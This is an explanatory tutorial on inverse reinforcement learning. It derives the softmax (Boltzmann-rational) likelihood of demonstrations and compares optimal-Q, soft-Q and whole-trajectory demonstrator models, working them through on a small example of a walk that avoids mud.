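# Learning a reward function from demonstrations with a softmax model of the demonstrator, and what happens when the demonstrator is taken to be perfectly rational

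## The task: inferring a reward from what someone did

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring a reward function from observed behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer specifies a reward, which assigns a number to each thing an agent may do, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. In IRL, the learner starts with a recording of someone's behaviour and looks for a reward that person could have been pursuing. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) introduced the first machine-learning algorithms for the problem, although control theorists had worked on essentially the same question since the 1960s under the name inverse optimal control.

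Inferring a reward from demonstrations is useful because people can often do a task well without being able to write down what they are optimising. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) uses the example of highway driving. A driver trades off following distance, speed, the kerb, pedestrians and a mild preference for the middle lane. Abbeel and Ng, though competent drivers, did not believe they could state the weights. Copying a driver's movements would not work because the traffic is different every time, but a reward also applies in situations that nobody demonstrated. The method can also work at scale. Rawat and Rust's survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes what they believe is the largest published application, in which engineers fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110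 million Google Maps trips and improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

### States, actions and values

The setting is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability p(s′|s,a) of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, a reward r(s,a), and a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. In IRL the learner is usually given all of this except the reward.

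A policy is a rule that gives, for each state, the probability of each action. The return of a trajectory (a sequence of states and actions) is its discounted total reward, r(s₀,a₀) + γr(s₁,a₁) + γ²r(s₂,a₂) and so on. Two kinds of value follow from this. The optimal value V*(s) is the highest expected return that any policy can achieve from state s. The optimal Q-value Q*(s,a) is the expected return of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards; the action a itself may be a poor one. The Bellman equation ties the two together:

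V*(s) = maxₐ Q*(s,a)

Q*(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ p(s′|s,a) V*(s′), with the sum running over next states s′.

When γ is below 1 and there are finitely many states and actions, these equations have exactly one solution, and a policy that takes an action with the highest Q* in every state is optimal. In a small problem that always ends, one can solve the equations by hand, working backwards from the end.

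Most of the IRL literature assumes a reward that is linear in features, r(s,a) = w·φ(s,a), where φ is a list of measurable quantities, such as metres travelled or collisions, and w is the list of weights that the learner wants to find. Brown and Niekum (2019) point out in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this is no real restriction, since a feature can be any nonlinear function of the state. The difficulty of representing a complex reward then falls on whoever chooses the features.

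Because the reward is linear in the features, a trajectory's return is the dot product of w and the trajectory's feature counts, which are the discounted sums of the features along it. Likewise, a policy's expected return is the dot product of w and its expected feature counts, so two policies with the same expected feature counts have the same expected return under every w. Abbeel and Ng's method relies on this fact. The Q-value of a fixed policy is also linear in w. Q* generally is not, because changing w can change which later behaviour is best, and therefore which feature counts w multiplies.

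### A walk with some mud in it

A very small problem can illustrate the whole method. A person at a junction, S, wants to reach a goal. The action Direct reaches it in two steps, one of them through mud. The action Round takes one dry step to a second junction, B. From B, Continue reaches the goal in three dry steps; Cut reaches it in two steps, one of them through mud; and Loop reaches it in five dry steps. Each action always has the same outcome and counts as one choice, however many steps it takes.

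The features are the number of steps and the number of mud cells. The four complete routes have these counts, with steps first: Direct (2,1), Round-Continue (4,0), Round-Cut (3,1) and Round-Loop (6,0). There is no discounting (γ = 1), which does no harm here because every route ends at the goal and nothing accrues afterwards. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) built a problem with the same structure from the road network around Pittsburgh. The states were more than 300,000 road segments, the demonstrations were taxi trips, and the destination was a state where penalties stopped.

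In the demonstration, the person takes Round and then Continue, which the learner records as the state-action pairs (S, Round) and (B, Continue). The learner does not know the true weights, which are (−1,−5). Each step adds −1 to the reward, and each mud cell adds a further −5. Under a rival hypothesis, the weights are (−1,−1), so the penalty for mud is the same as for one extra step.

We compute the Q-values backward, starting at B. Under the true weights, Continue is worth 3 × (−1) = −3, Cut is worth 2 × (−1) + 1 × (−5) = −7, and Loop is worth −5. V*(B) is the highest of these, −3. At S, Direct is worth −2 − 5 = −7. Round gives a reward of −1 and leads to B, so it is worth −1 + V*(B) = −4. We fill the last column the same way, using the rival weights.

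| State | Action | Counts (steps, mud) | Q* under (−1,−5) | Q* under (−1,−1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | Direct | (2,1) | −7 | −3 |
| S | Round | (1,0), then the best route from B | −4 | −4 |
| B | Continue | (3,0) | −3 | −3 |
| B | Cut | (2,1) | −7 | −3 |
| B | Loop | (5,0) | −5 | −5 |

The value gap of an action is the Q-value of the best action in that state minus the Q-value of the action taken. Under the true weights, both of the person's choices have a gap of 0. Under the rival weights, Round has a gap of 1 because Direct is better by 1, and Continue has a gap of 0 because it ties with Cut. All the evidence against the rival weights therefore comes from the choice of Round at S, which a perfect optimiser with those weights would not have made.

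### Why behaviour does not pick out one reward

Suppose the learner requires only that the weights make the demonstration optimal. The true weights qualify. So do (−2,−10), which double everything, and (−1,−20), which belong to a person who detests mud. The weights (0,−1) also qualify, because a person who does not mind walking has no reason to avoid the longer way. Even (0,0) qualifies, because every route is then worth 0, which makes the demonstration optimal along with everything else the person might have done.

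The last case extends beyond this example. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that every policy is equally good when the reward is zero everywhere. The all-zero reward therefore fits any behaviour in any environment, and a procedure that only looks for *a* reward consistent with the data may return it. IRL is ill-posed in the sense that the data do not determine the reward.

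More demonstrations reduce the ambiguity that comes from having seen few states, but some ambiguity remains however many the learner sees. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, note that even perfect information about optimal behaviour leaves the reward unidentified. The learner can choose a single reward on some further principle, or keep the feasible reward set, which contains every reward that satisfies all the constraints drawn from the data. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, preferred a probability distribution over rewards. They gave a four-state example in which at least three quite different rewards, each with its high value at a different state, explain the same policy, and concluded that a typical IRL problem contains too little information to determine a single reward.

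A deeper ambiguity comes from our assumption so far that the person tries to get a high return. Without that assumption, the walk from S fits someone with weights (1,5) who is trying to get as *little* reward as possible. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) shows more generally that if we allow any rule for turning rewards into behaviour, the person's rule might ignore the reward and always produce the recorded actions, in which case the recording carries no information about the reward. A model of the demonstrator therefore has to come from outside the data, and choosing one is a substantive assumption that deserves as much suspicion as the choice of features.

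### Why the model of the demonstrator is noisy

If we assume that the person always acts optimally, a single mistake can badly distort the reward we infer. Suppose the same person makes the trip again on another day and, lost in thought, takes Round and then Loop. If both trips are optimal, Continue and Loop must be equally good. Three steps must then be as good as five, so the weight on steps has to be 0, and we would wrongly conclude from one absent-minded detour that the person does not care about distance. If the person also makes a third trip by Direct, the weight on mud must be 0 too, which leaves only the all-zero reward.

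Real recordings contain plenty of such trips. Ziebart and colleagues described their more than 100,000 miles of taxi data as inherently noisy. They objected to earlier methods that look for a reward under which the demonstrated behaviour beats every alternative by a clear margin. Those methods work poorly when no such reward exists, whether because the driver is imperfect or because the model of the world leaves out something the driver could see. Rawat and Rust point out that in theory an MDP almost always has a single best action in each state, yet the choices analysts observe vary from one occasion to the next. Economists usually attribute this variation to something the person saw and the analyst did not, while IRL researchers more often attribute it to error. Either way, the learner needs a model that gives inferior actions some probability.

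The standard model is a softmax-rational, or Boltzmann-rational, demonstrator, who chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(β times its value):

P(a|s) = exp(βQ*(s,a)) / Σ exp(βQ*(s,b)), with the sum running over all actions b available in s.

The rationality parameter β sets how strongly the demonstrator favours better actions. At β = 0 the choice is random. As β grows, the probability of any action worse than the best one shrinks towards zero. Under the rival weights, Round is worse than Direct by 1 at S. A demonstrator with β = 1 would take Round about 27 per cent of the time, and one with β = 5 less than 1 per cent of the time. So the demonstration counts against the rival weights in both cases, but only mildly when β = 1.

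β has other names in the literature. Ramachandran and Amir, who introduced this likelihood to IRL, wrote it as α and described it as the degree of confidence in the expert's ability to choose well. Physicists call it an inverse temperature, and economists call it precision. Rawat and Rust use the letter β for the discount factor. In the softmax model, the size of β is meaningful only once the unit of reward is fixed, because the formula depends only on the product of β and a difference in value. Multiplying all the weights by ten and dividing β by ten leaves every probability unchanged.

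Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, derives the softmax formula from two requirements on choice. A better action must be more probable than a worse one, and the ratio of two actions' probabilities must depend only on the difference between their Q-values, so that adding a third option does not change it. With three or more actions, the ratio of a to c must equal the ratio of a to b times the ratio of b to c, while the corresponding differences in Q-value add. The ratio must therefore be an increasing function of the difference that turns sums into products, and only the exponential does that. A rule that takes the best action most of the time and otherwise picks at random does not meet these requirements.

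Pitis offers the derivation as a standard for designing agents, not as a finding about people. It also shows that the model fails when one action is listed as two. If a map listed Cut twice, once for the left side of the puddle and once for the right, the formula would double the weight of cutting across relative to Continue, though the person at B faces the same decision. The choice of how to list the actions therefore affects the inferred reward.

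The formula also assumes that the person is pursuing the reward rather than exploring, and that their habits do not change during the recording. These assumptions are reasonable for a commuter on a familiar walk, but not for a visitor on their first day. Ramachandran and Amir state both. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) makes the same distinction, noting that softmax choice describes a failure to fully optimise the true reward and does not in itself model someone still learning what they like.

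### The order of the work

After choosing features and a model of the demonstrator, the practitioner writes the likelihood, which is the probability of the recorded actions under a candidate reward. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, write it in the usual way, as a product with one softmax factor for each state-action pair. The practitioner then either finds the weights w that make the demonstration most probable or computes a distribution over weights. Both methods require a value of β, which the practitioner must set beforehand or estimate from data. Alternatively, the practitioner can let β go to infinity, which turns the likelihood into a list of inequalities requiring that what the person did was at least as good as the alternatives, and solve those for w.

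## Writing the likelihood of a demonstrated trajectory

A demonstration records both states and actions, but the person controls only the actions. To write its likelihood, we therefore start from the probability of the whole record and find which parts of that probability depend on the weights w.

### From the whole record to a product of choices

Let the demonstration D be the sequence s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on up to sₙ, aₙ. By the chain rule of probability, the probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its items, each conditional on everything before it:

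P(D|w) = P(s₀|w) × P(a₀|s₀,w) × P(s₁|s₀,a₀,w) × P(a₁|s₀,a₀,s₁,w) × …

This line holds for any person in any world. The Markov property removes the earlier history from the state terms. The weights w also drop out of these terms, because they affect the next state only through the person's action, so each state term becomes p(sₜ₊₁|sₜ,aₜ). If the starting state does not depend on w either, the first term is p(s₀).

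To shorten the action terms, we need an assumption about the person. A stationary policy is one that gives the same action probabilities whenever the person is in the same state, whatever the time and whatever happened earlier. If the person follows such a policy π, each action term becomes π(aₜ|sₜ,w). Writing Π for a product over the steps t, we get:

P(D|w) = p(s₀) × Π p(sₜ₊₁|sₜ,aₜ) × Π π(aₜ|sₜ,w)

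The last step puts the softmax model in place of π:

P(D|w) = p(s₀) × Π p(sₜ₊₁|sₜ,aₜ) × Π [ exp(βQ*(sₜ,aₜ)) / Σ exp(βQ*(sₜ,b)) ]

The sum is over all actions b available in sₜ, and the learner computes every Q* under the candidate weights w. A practitioner can replace Q* with soft Q-values.

### When the dynamics cancel

Let C stand for the initial-state term and the transition terms together, and L(w) for the product of softmax factors. Bayes' theorem gives the posterior, which is the probability of w after seeing the demonstration:

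P(w|D) = C × L(w) × P(w) / Σ C × L(w′) × P(w′) = L(w) × P(w) / Σ L(w′) × P(w′)

Here P(w) is the prior probability of the weights, and the sum runs over all candidates w′. C is the same for every candidate, so it cancels. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, proved this for any stationary policy, softmax or not. A learner who wants only the most probable w can also ignore C, because multiplying every score by the same number does not change which one is highest.

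The dynamics still matter, because Q* depends on them. Suppose the path from S to B were closed one day in ten, and the person found it open. The transition term would multiply every candidate's likelihood by 0.9 and cancel. But the risk of closure would also change the value of Round, and that effect would remain in the softmax factors.

C does not cancel if the learner has to infer the dynamics along with the reward. Candidates then differ in their transition probabilities, so the recorded transitions are evidence about which ones are right. Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024) drop the transition terms for the main method in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and treat joint inference as a separate extension. The actions also become ambiguous, since someone who avoids a bridge may dislike it or may know that it is often shut. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis note that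 keeping a distribution over possible dynamics is often manageable, but computing the best policy under that distribution is harder.

The initial-state term stays if the person chose where to start. A walker who hates mud may start on the dry side of the park, which makes the starting point evidence about w. The term also stays if someone selected the recordings, for instance by keeping only the trips that ended with clean shoes. If a recording contains states but not actions, the learner has to sum over the actions that could have connected the states, and the transition probabilities inside that sum cannot be factored out.

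### Reading the logarithm

In practice the learner works with the logarithm of L(w), which turns the product into a sum. Write Δ(s,a) for the value gap, V*(s) − Q*(s,a). Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax by exp(βV*(s)) and taking logs gives, for each recorded choice:

log π(a|s,w) = −βΔ(s,a) − log Σ exp(−βΔ(s,b))

The first term is a penalty proportional to how much worse the chosen action was than the best one. It is zero for an optimal choice and grows without limit as the choice gets worse. The second term is a correction for near-ties. The best action contributes exp(0) = 1 to the sum, so the correction is close to zero when every other action is much worse, and it reaches the logarithm of the number of actions when all of them are equally good. The correction lowers the score of a candidate reward function under which other actions are nearly as good as the best one. An action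 listed twice adds two terms to the sum, which is how the double counting of Cut would enter the likelihood.

For the walk at β = 1, the two recorded choices come out as follows.

| Weights | Choice | β × gap | Correction | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True (−1,−5) | Round at S | 0 | 0.049 | 0.953 |
| True (−1,−5) | Continue at B | 0 | 0.143 | 0.867 |
| Rival (−1,−1) | Round at S | 1 | 0.313 | 0.269 |
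| Rival (−1,−1) | Continue at B | 0 | 0.759 | 0.468 |

Every transition in the walk is certain and the start is fixed, so C = 1 and each likelihood is the product of the action probabilities. The true weights give 0.953 × 0.867 = 0.826, and the rival weights give 0.269 × 0.468 = 0.126. The demonstration is therefore about 6.6 times as probable under the true weights.

When we looked at value gaps alone, only the choice at S counted against the rival weights. With a noisy demonstrator, the choice at B counts too. Continue ties with Cut at B under the rival weights, so a person with those weights would take Continue less than half the time, compared with 87 per cent of the time for a person with the true weights. The choice at S contributes a factor of about 3.5 to the ratio, and the choice at B a factor of about 1.9.

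If the two candidates have equal priors, the posterior probability of the true weights is 0.826 / (0.826 + 0.126), or about 87 per cent. If the true weights have a prior of one in ten, it is about 42 per cent. The posterior also depends on which candidates are included. The all-zero reward makes every choice random, so its likelihood is 1/2 × 1/3, or 0.167. This is higher than the rival's 0.126, so the rival weights explain this walk worse than random choice does. Adding the all-zero reward as a third candidate, with equal priors for all three, lowers the posterior probability of the true weights to about 74 per cent.

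### The normaliser in Ramachandran and Amir's paper

Most later work traces this likelihood to Ramachandran and Amir, but their 2007 paper does not quite contain the formula above. They assume a stationary policy, so they write the likelihood as a product over state-action pairs. Each pair has probability exp(αQ*) divided by a constant Zᵢ, where α corresponds to β. They then combine the factors into one exponential of α times the sum of the Q-values, divided by a single constant Z. They do not specify what Zᵢ or Z is a sum over.

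Ramachandran and Amir's two lines are the same, and both match L(w), if we read Zᵢ as the sum over the actions available in the i-th state and Z as the product of all the Zᵢ. But Z then depends on the reward, because the Q-values in it do. They treat Z as a constant, and in the proof that their sampling algorithm converges quickly, they drop it and keep only α times the sum of the Q-values.

This shortcut fails badly on the walk. The recorded actions have Q-values of −4 and −3 under both the true weights and the rival weights, so without the normaliser the two candidates tie exactly and the demonstration can't distinguish them. Worse, the all-zero reward scores exp(0) = 1, about 1,100 times the true weights' exp(−7). The weights (1,0), which belong to someone who enjoys every step and would have preferred Loop, score even higher. A choice is informative because of how its value compares with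 those of the alternatives, which appear only in the denominator.

Hoegerman and Losey (2023), in *Reward Learning with Intractable Normalizing Functions*, studied the same mistake in robotics, using a model in which the person picks a whole trajectory at once. They proved that a learner can ignore the normaliser if it is the same for every candidate reward. With a linear reward and weights of unit length, this requires the feature counts of all possible trajectories to form a sphere centred on zero, which is rare in real tasks. In their simplest example, a robot must learn whether to hold a cup upright or on its side. The "upright" reward is higher than the other at every angle the person might show, so a robot that ignores the normaliser and assumes a very rational teacher always learns "upright", even when the person demonstrates holding the cup on its side. Ignoring the normaliser also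 gave the largest errors in all three of their simulated manipulation tasks.

Later authors mostly corrected the formula without comment. Choi and Kim, in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, attribute to Ramachandran and Amir a likelihood with an explicit sum over actions in each state. Topper, Velasquez and Atia (2024), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards*, derive a likelihood with one exponential in the numerator and a product of per-state sums in the denominator. Mandyam, Li and colleagues (2023), in *KD-BIRL*, quote the 2007 likelihood only up to proportionality, so the reader has to guess the missing constant. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis called the exponential form an "ad hoc choice" and probably the weakest point of the approach, and used a softmax policy normalised in each state instead. A practitioner should also normalise in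 each state, and recompute the denominators every time w changes.

### Fragments, repeated trips and several people

Each softmax factor is conditional on the state in which the person made the choice, so the learner does not need to know how they got there. If the recording had started at B, the learner would have only the factor for Continue and a likelihood ratio of 1.9 instead of 6.6, but the calculation would still be valid. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, count the ability to use partial demonstrations, or even disconnected state-action pairs, among the main advantages of the Bayesian approach. Methods that compare total feature counts need complete trips. The order of the pairs does not matter either, so for a given β the learner can summarise any amount of data by how often the person took each action in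 each state.

Each additional trip multiplies the likelihood by more factors. The trips can come from different people, provided those people share the same reward. They need not be equally careful, because each person's factors can have their own β.

The trips can even take place in different environments. Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2024), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, multiply the likelihoods of demonstrations from different mazes, computing the Q-values for each maze separately under one shared reward. In one of their examples, the reward has three goal squares, and an expert in a fixed maze would only walk to the nearest. The learner moved the walls between demonstrations, so it observed the expert walking to all three.

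### What the product takes for granted

The derivation assumes that the person's choices are independent given the Q-values, so a slip at one junction does not make a slip at the next more likely. This assumption fails for people who are lost in thought or acting out of habit. If a commuter makes the recorded walk on ten days, the formula raises the ratio of 6.6 to the tenth power and favours the true weights by about 150 million to one. But if the commuter chose the route once and has followed it without thinking ever since, the ten trips provide little more evidence than the first, and a learner that treats them as independent will be far too confident.

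Hoegerman and Losey found a related dependence when ten people physically corrected a robot arm's motion. A learner that allowed each correction to build on the previous one estimated the intended reward more accurately than one that treated the corrections as separate. Participants often seemed to be fixing a mistake in their previous correction.

The recorded state must also contain everything that affects the choice. Topper and colleagues describe a task in which an agent has to reach a charging station but should first dry itself on a towel if it has been in water. The same move from the same square can be right or wrong depending on where the agent has been. They solve this by adding the relevant history to the state. The product form then applies again, with separate Q-values for "here and wet" and "here and dry".

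Stationarity assumes that the demonstrator doesn't learn during the recording. In *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, Giles and Chan (2020) simulated demonstrators who were still learning about a 5 × 5 grid, then used an algorithm that assumed a stationary demonstrator to infer which of 25 candidate rewards was the true one. After 181 trajectories, the algorithm gave the true reward a probability barely above the 4 per cent expected from a blind guess. The early trajectories did the most harm, which is a good reason to let people practise before recording them.

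Giles and Chan's fix keeps the chain rule and replaces only the stationary policy. For each candidate reward, the algorithm works out what the demonstrator would have learned from the trips so far, and uses the resulting policy for the next factor. A learner modelled this way can reveal more than an expert. Suppose two buttons each give an apple or a banana with equal probability. An expert knows that the choice makes no difference, so the expert's presses reveal nothing. A beginner who gets an apple and presses the same button again has shown a liking for apples. However, *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* proves that if we know only that a learner's average shortfall from the best behaviour shrinks to zero, no algorithm can guarantee to recover the size of their rewards, although an algorithm can find out which actions are best.

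The last assumption is that the person is doing the task, not teaching it. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2026; first presented in 2016) uses the ordinary softmax product for someone doing a task. For someone showing it, the paper makes a trajectory's probability proportional to a power of the posterior probability that an observer would assign to the true reward after watching. A teacher in this model favors routes that better rule out other reward functions, even if those routes are longer.

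In their first experiment, 59 people moved to one of three possible goals on a grid. Some earned a bonus for reaching the goal, while the rest, the teachers, earned one based on how well a partner did after watching them. On the three trials where the model predicted a difference between the groups, the teachers took the route that revealed more about their goal 1.8 times on average, compared with 1.05 for the other group. In a second experiment, coloured tiles were either safe or cost points. People doing the task walked straight to the end, while teachers crossed several safe colours and sometimes went back and forth between them.

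A standard IRL algorithm learned better from the teachers, even though it assumed that everyone was merely doing the task. Safe tiles carried no penalty, so wandering over them was consistent with the true reward. On our walk, every step is penalised. If a parent takes Round and then Loop to make a child notice how carefully they avoid the mud, a learner using the softmax likelihood will assume the parent chose the detour only for its reward. At B, Loop is more than four times as probable under the weights (0,−5) as under the true weights, so the learner will lean towards concluding that the parent does not mind walking.

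## Choosing which values enter the softmax: optimal Q, soft Q or whole-trajectory return

The likelihood in the last section put Q* into the softmax, which assumes that the person judges each action as if they would choose perfectly from then on. Two other models are at least as common. One replaces Q* with soft Q-values, which assume that later choices also follow a softmax. The other treats the whole trajectory as a single choice and puts its return into the softmax.

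Researchers use "Boltzmann-rational" for all three choices, so readers have to check the formula to know which values a paper uses. For example, *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* uses the term for a learner whose estimates approach Q*, and cites a 2010 paper by Ziebart and colleagues whose model uses soft Q-values.

### Three models and one walk

The soft-Q model still has the person choose one action at a time, but it takes its values from the soft Bellman equation:

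Vsoft(s) = (1/β) log Σ exp(βQsoft(s,b)), with the sum running over all actions b available in s

Qsoft(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ p(s′|s,a) Vsoft(s′), with the sum running over next states s′.

The soft Bellman equation differs from the ordinary one only in using a log-sum-exp in place of the maximum. The log-sum-exp is at least as large as the maximum and exceeds it by at most 1/β times the logarithm of the number of actions. The gap is largest when several actions are nearly as good as the best one. As β grows, the soft values approach the optimal ones.

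The whole-trajectory model gives a trajectory τ with return R(τ) the probability

P(τ) = exp(βR(τ)) / Σ exp(βR(τ′)), with the sum running over every trajectory τ′ the person could have taken.

On the walk at β = 1, with the true weights, the three actions at B are worth −3, −7 and −5. Their log-sum-exp is −2.857, which is above the optimal value of −3. Round is therefore worth −3.857 instead of −4, and its probability rises from 0.953 to 0.959. Nothing follows the choice at B, so soft Q and Q* are the same there, and the probability of Continue is still 0.867. The soft-Q likelihood is 0.959 × 0.867 = 0.831, compared with 0.826 under Q*.

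The whole-trajectory model uses the returns of the four routes, which are −7 (Direct), −4 (Round-Continue), −8 (Round-Cut) and −6 (Round-Loop). The probability of Round-Continue is exp(−4) divided by the sum of the four exponentials, which is also 0.831.

| Likelihood of the demonstration | True (−1,−5) | Rival (−1,−1) | All-zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q* | 0.826 | 0.126 | 0.167 |
| Soft Q | 0.831 | 0.206 | 0.250 |
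| Whole trajectory | 0.831 | 0.206 | 0.250 |

The three models differ little under the true weights but considerably under the rival weights, and inference depends on both. The demonstration favours the true weights by 6.6 to 1 under Q* and by 4.0 to 1 under the other two models. Under the rival weights, Continue and Cut tie at B, which raises B's value from −3 under Q* to −2.24 under soft Q, and the probability of Round from 27 to 44 per cent. The cause is easiest to see with an all-zero reward. A softmax over Q* then takes Round half the time, while the other two models take it three quarters of the time, because three of the four routes begin that way.

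### Why soft Q and whole-trajectory return agree without chance

The match between the last two rows holds in any deterministic problem in which every trajectory ends and there is no discounting. The proof takes a few lines. By the definition of Vsoft, the soft-Q model's probability for an action is exp(β(Qsoft(s,a) − Vsoft(s))). Because each action leads to a single known next state, Qsoft(sₜ,aₜ) is just r(sₜ,aₜ) + Vsoft(sₜ₊₁). The logarithm of the trajectory's probability is then

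β Σ [ r(sₜ,aₜ) + Vsoft(sₜ₊₁) − Vsoft(sₜ) ], with the sum running over the steps t.

Each intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. The final state has value 0, so the trajectory's log-probability is β(R(τ) − Vsoft(s₀)), and its probability is exp(βR(τ)) divided by exp(βVsoft(s₀)). The divisor is the same for every trajectory from s₀, and the probabilities must sum to 1, so the divisor must equal the sum of exp(βR(τ′)) over all trajectories from s₀, which gives the whole-trajectory model.

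Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove a version of this result that allows discounting. When γ is below 1, the intermediate values cancel only if one raises the probability of the choice at step t to the power γᵗ. The resulting "discounted likelihood" is not a true probability distribution. In a discounted problem, a softmax over discounted returns and a softmax over soft Q-values are therefore different models, even when transitions are deterministic.

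The equivalence also explains some of the confusion over names. *Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that when the dynamics are deterministic, the 2010 model of Ziebart and colleagues is identical to their 2008 trajectory model. The two are therefore interchangeable for deterministic problems such as mazes and road maps.

### How chance separates them

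Suppose a person chooses between a safe option that pays 1 and a coin toss that pays +2 or −2 with equal probability. Q* is the expected payoff, which is 1 for the safe option and 0 for the coin toss. At β = 1, a softmax over Q* gives the coin toss a probability of 27 per cent. Soft Q gives the same probability because no choice follows the toss.

The usual way to extend the whole-trajectory model to chance events is to multiply each trajectory's exp(return) by the probability of its chance events. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) derives this form. The safe trajectory has weight exp(1) = 2.72, and the two coin trajectories have weights 0.5 × exp(2) = 3.69 and 0.5 × exp(−2) = 0.07. The model therefore gives the coin a probability of 58 per cent, although the coin has the lower expected return.

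The model also gives "takes the coin and wins" an impossible probability of 57 per cent, since a fair coin wins only half the time even for someone who always takes it. The error arises because the model treats the outcome of the toss as partly the person's choice. Levine shows that this replaces the average value of the next state with the logarithm of the average exponentiated value, so one very good outcome can outweigh several terrible ones. In the example, this gives the coin a value of 1.32.

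A higher β makes the problem worse. At β = 5, the whole-trajectory model picks the coin about 99 per cent of the time, while a softmax over Q* picks it less than 1 per cent of the time. In the whole-trajectory model, β therefore measures appetite for risk instead of rationality, and a learner that uses this model will misread sensible people. At β = 1, a softmax over Q* predicts that someone takes the safe option 73 per cent of the time. If the learner sees this behaviour, it has to conclude that the safe option pays about 2.3.

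Gleave and Toyer describe a related fault in terms of entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is. The entropy of a distribution over trajectories comes partly from the person's choices and partly from the world's random transitions, so a model that maximises the total is biased towards actions with uncertain outcomes. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) calls the part from random transitions "bonus entropy". Ziebart's later model removes it by maximising only causal entropy, which measures the randomness of each choice given what the person knew at the time. This produces the soft Bellman equation.

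### What a soft value assumes about the person

The soft-Q model describes people who act as if spreading their choices across actions were worth something in itself, not people who foresee their own mistakes. At B, under the true weights, the softmax person earns −3.30 on average, because they sometimes take Loop or Cut. Someone who foresaw those mistakes and regretted them would value B at −3.30, below the −3 of the best action. The soft value of B is −2.86, which is above −3. It equals the average of −3.30 plus 0.44, the entropy of the choice at B.

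Rawat and Rust report that economists find it odd to assume that people care about the entropy of their own policy. Economists derive the same equations without that assumption. At each junction, the person sees a private bonus or penalty for every action, such as sunshine on one path or a barking dog on another, and takes the action whose value plus bonus or penalty is highest. The analyst can't see these private amounts. If they are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a bell-shaped curve with a longer upper tail, the person's choices look like a softmax. The walker at S also knows that they will see new bonuses and penalties at B before choosing there. The expected value of the best total at B is the log-sum-exp, which increases with the number of paths because at least one of them is more likely to have a large bonus.

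On this reading, a demonstrator modeled with soft Q makes no mistakes. A softmax over Q* instead describes a demonstrator who sometimes makes mistakes but plans as if they never will. Which model is more plausible depends on why the recorded choices vary.

### Demonstrations as one kind of choice

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) generalizes the whole-trajectory model into a framework that also covers evidence other than demonstrations. The framework's choice set contains the options the person was choosing from, whether or not anyone listed them. Its grounding maps each option to a trajectory, or to a probability distribution over trajectories, so that the learner can work out the option's reward. The person picks an option with probability proportional to exp(β times the expected reward of its grounding).

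For a demonstration, the choice set is every trajectory the person could have shown, and each trajectory grounds to itself. When someone switches a robot off, the choice set is "off", which grounds to what the robot had done so far followed by standing still, and "do nothing", which grounds to the robot's planned trajectory. Switching the robot off is therefore evidence that standing still was better than continuing with the plan.

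Instructions work the same way. Suppose the person at S can say either "stay dry" or "take the short way". "Stay dry" grounds to an even mixture of the two dry routes, worth −5 on average under the true weights, and "take the short way" grounds to Direct, worth −7. At β = 1, the person says "stay dry" 88 per cent of the time. Under the rival weights, where Direct is worth −3, they say it 12 per cent of the time.

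This framework takes the expectation inside the exponential, so it handles the coin correctly if the choice set is {safe, coin}. The coin then grounds to an even mixture of +2 and −2, with an expected value of 0, and the person picks it 27 per cent of the time. The 58 per cent figure comes from including "coin and win" in the choice set, as if a person could select it.

In a footnote, Jeon and colleagues allow a variant of their formalism in which options ground to actions and Q* replaces the reward. Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian IRL uses Q* at each state, so it fits only this variant, applied once per choice, although Jeon and colleagues state that it fits their formalism exactly.

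Jeon and colleagues also give a reason for the exponential. They start from Herbert Simon's proposal that people satisfice, or settle for an option that is good enough, and model such a person as one whose expected reward falls short of the best available by some amount ε. Of the many distributions over options with that shortfall, the one with the highest entropy assumes nothing else about the person. This distribution is the softmax, with a β that falls as ε rises. On the walk, a person with β = 1 loses an average of 0.41 in reward per trip compared with the best route, while a person who picks routes at random loses 2.25. The derivation lets us interpret β in terms of expected loss, but it isn't evidence that people choose this way, because the modeller picks the highest-entropy distribution only for lack of other information.

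Their framework makes the choice set explicit, and they warn that a learner can get an implicit one wrong.

### Soft or hard values: what Pitis's axioms decide

Pitis derives the softmax formula from two requirements on choice, but these do not determine which values go into it. Pitis determines the values with further axioms, based on a distinction between chance, which the world imposes on an agent, and choice, which the agent controls.

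Pitis uses standard expected utility theory to handle chance, so a lottery is worth the average of its outcomes, but applies it only to lotteries over deterministic plans. Under a further consistency axiom, the agent ranks two plans that begin with the same action by what follows. Together, these assumptions give the ordinary Bellman relation between the value of an action and the values of the states it leads to, but they don't determine the value of a state in which the agent will choose at random.

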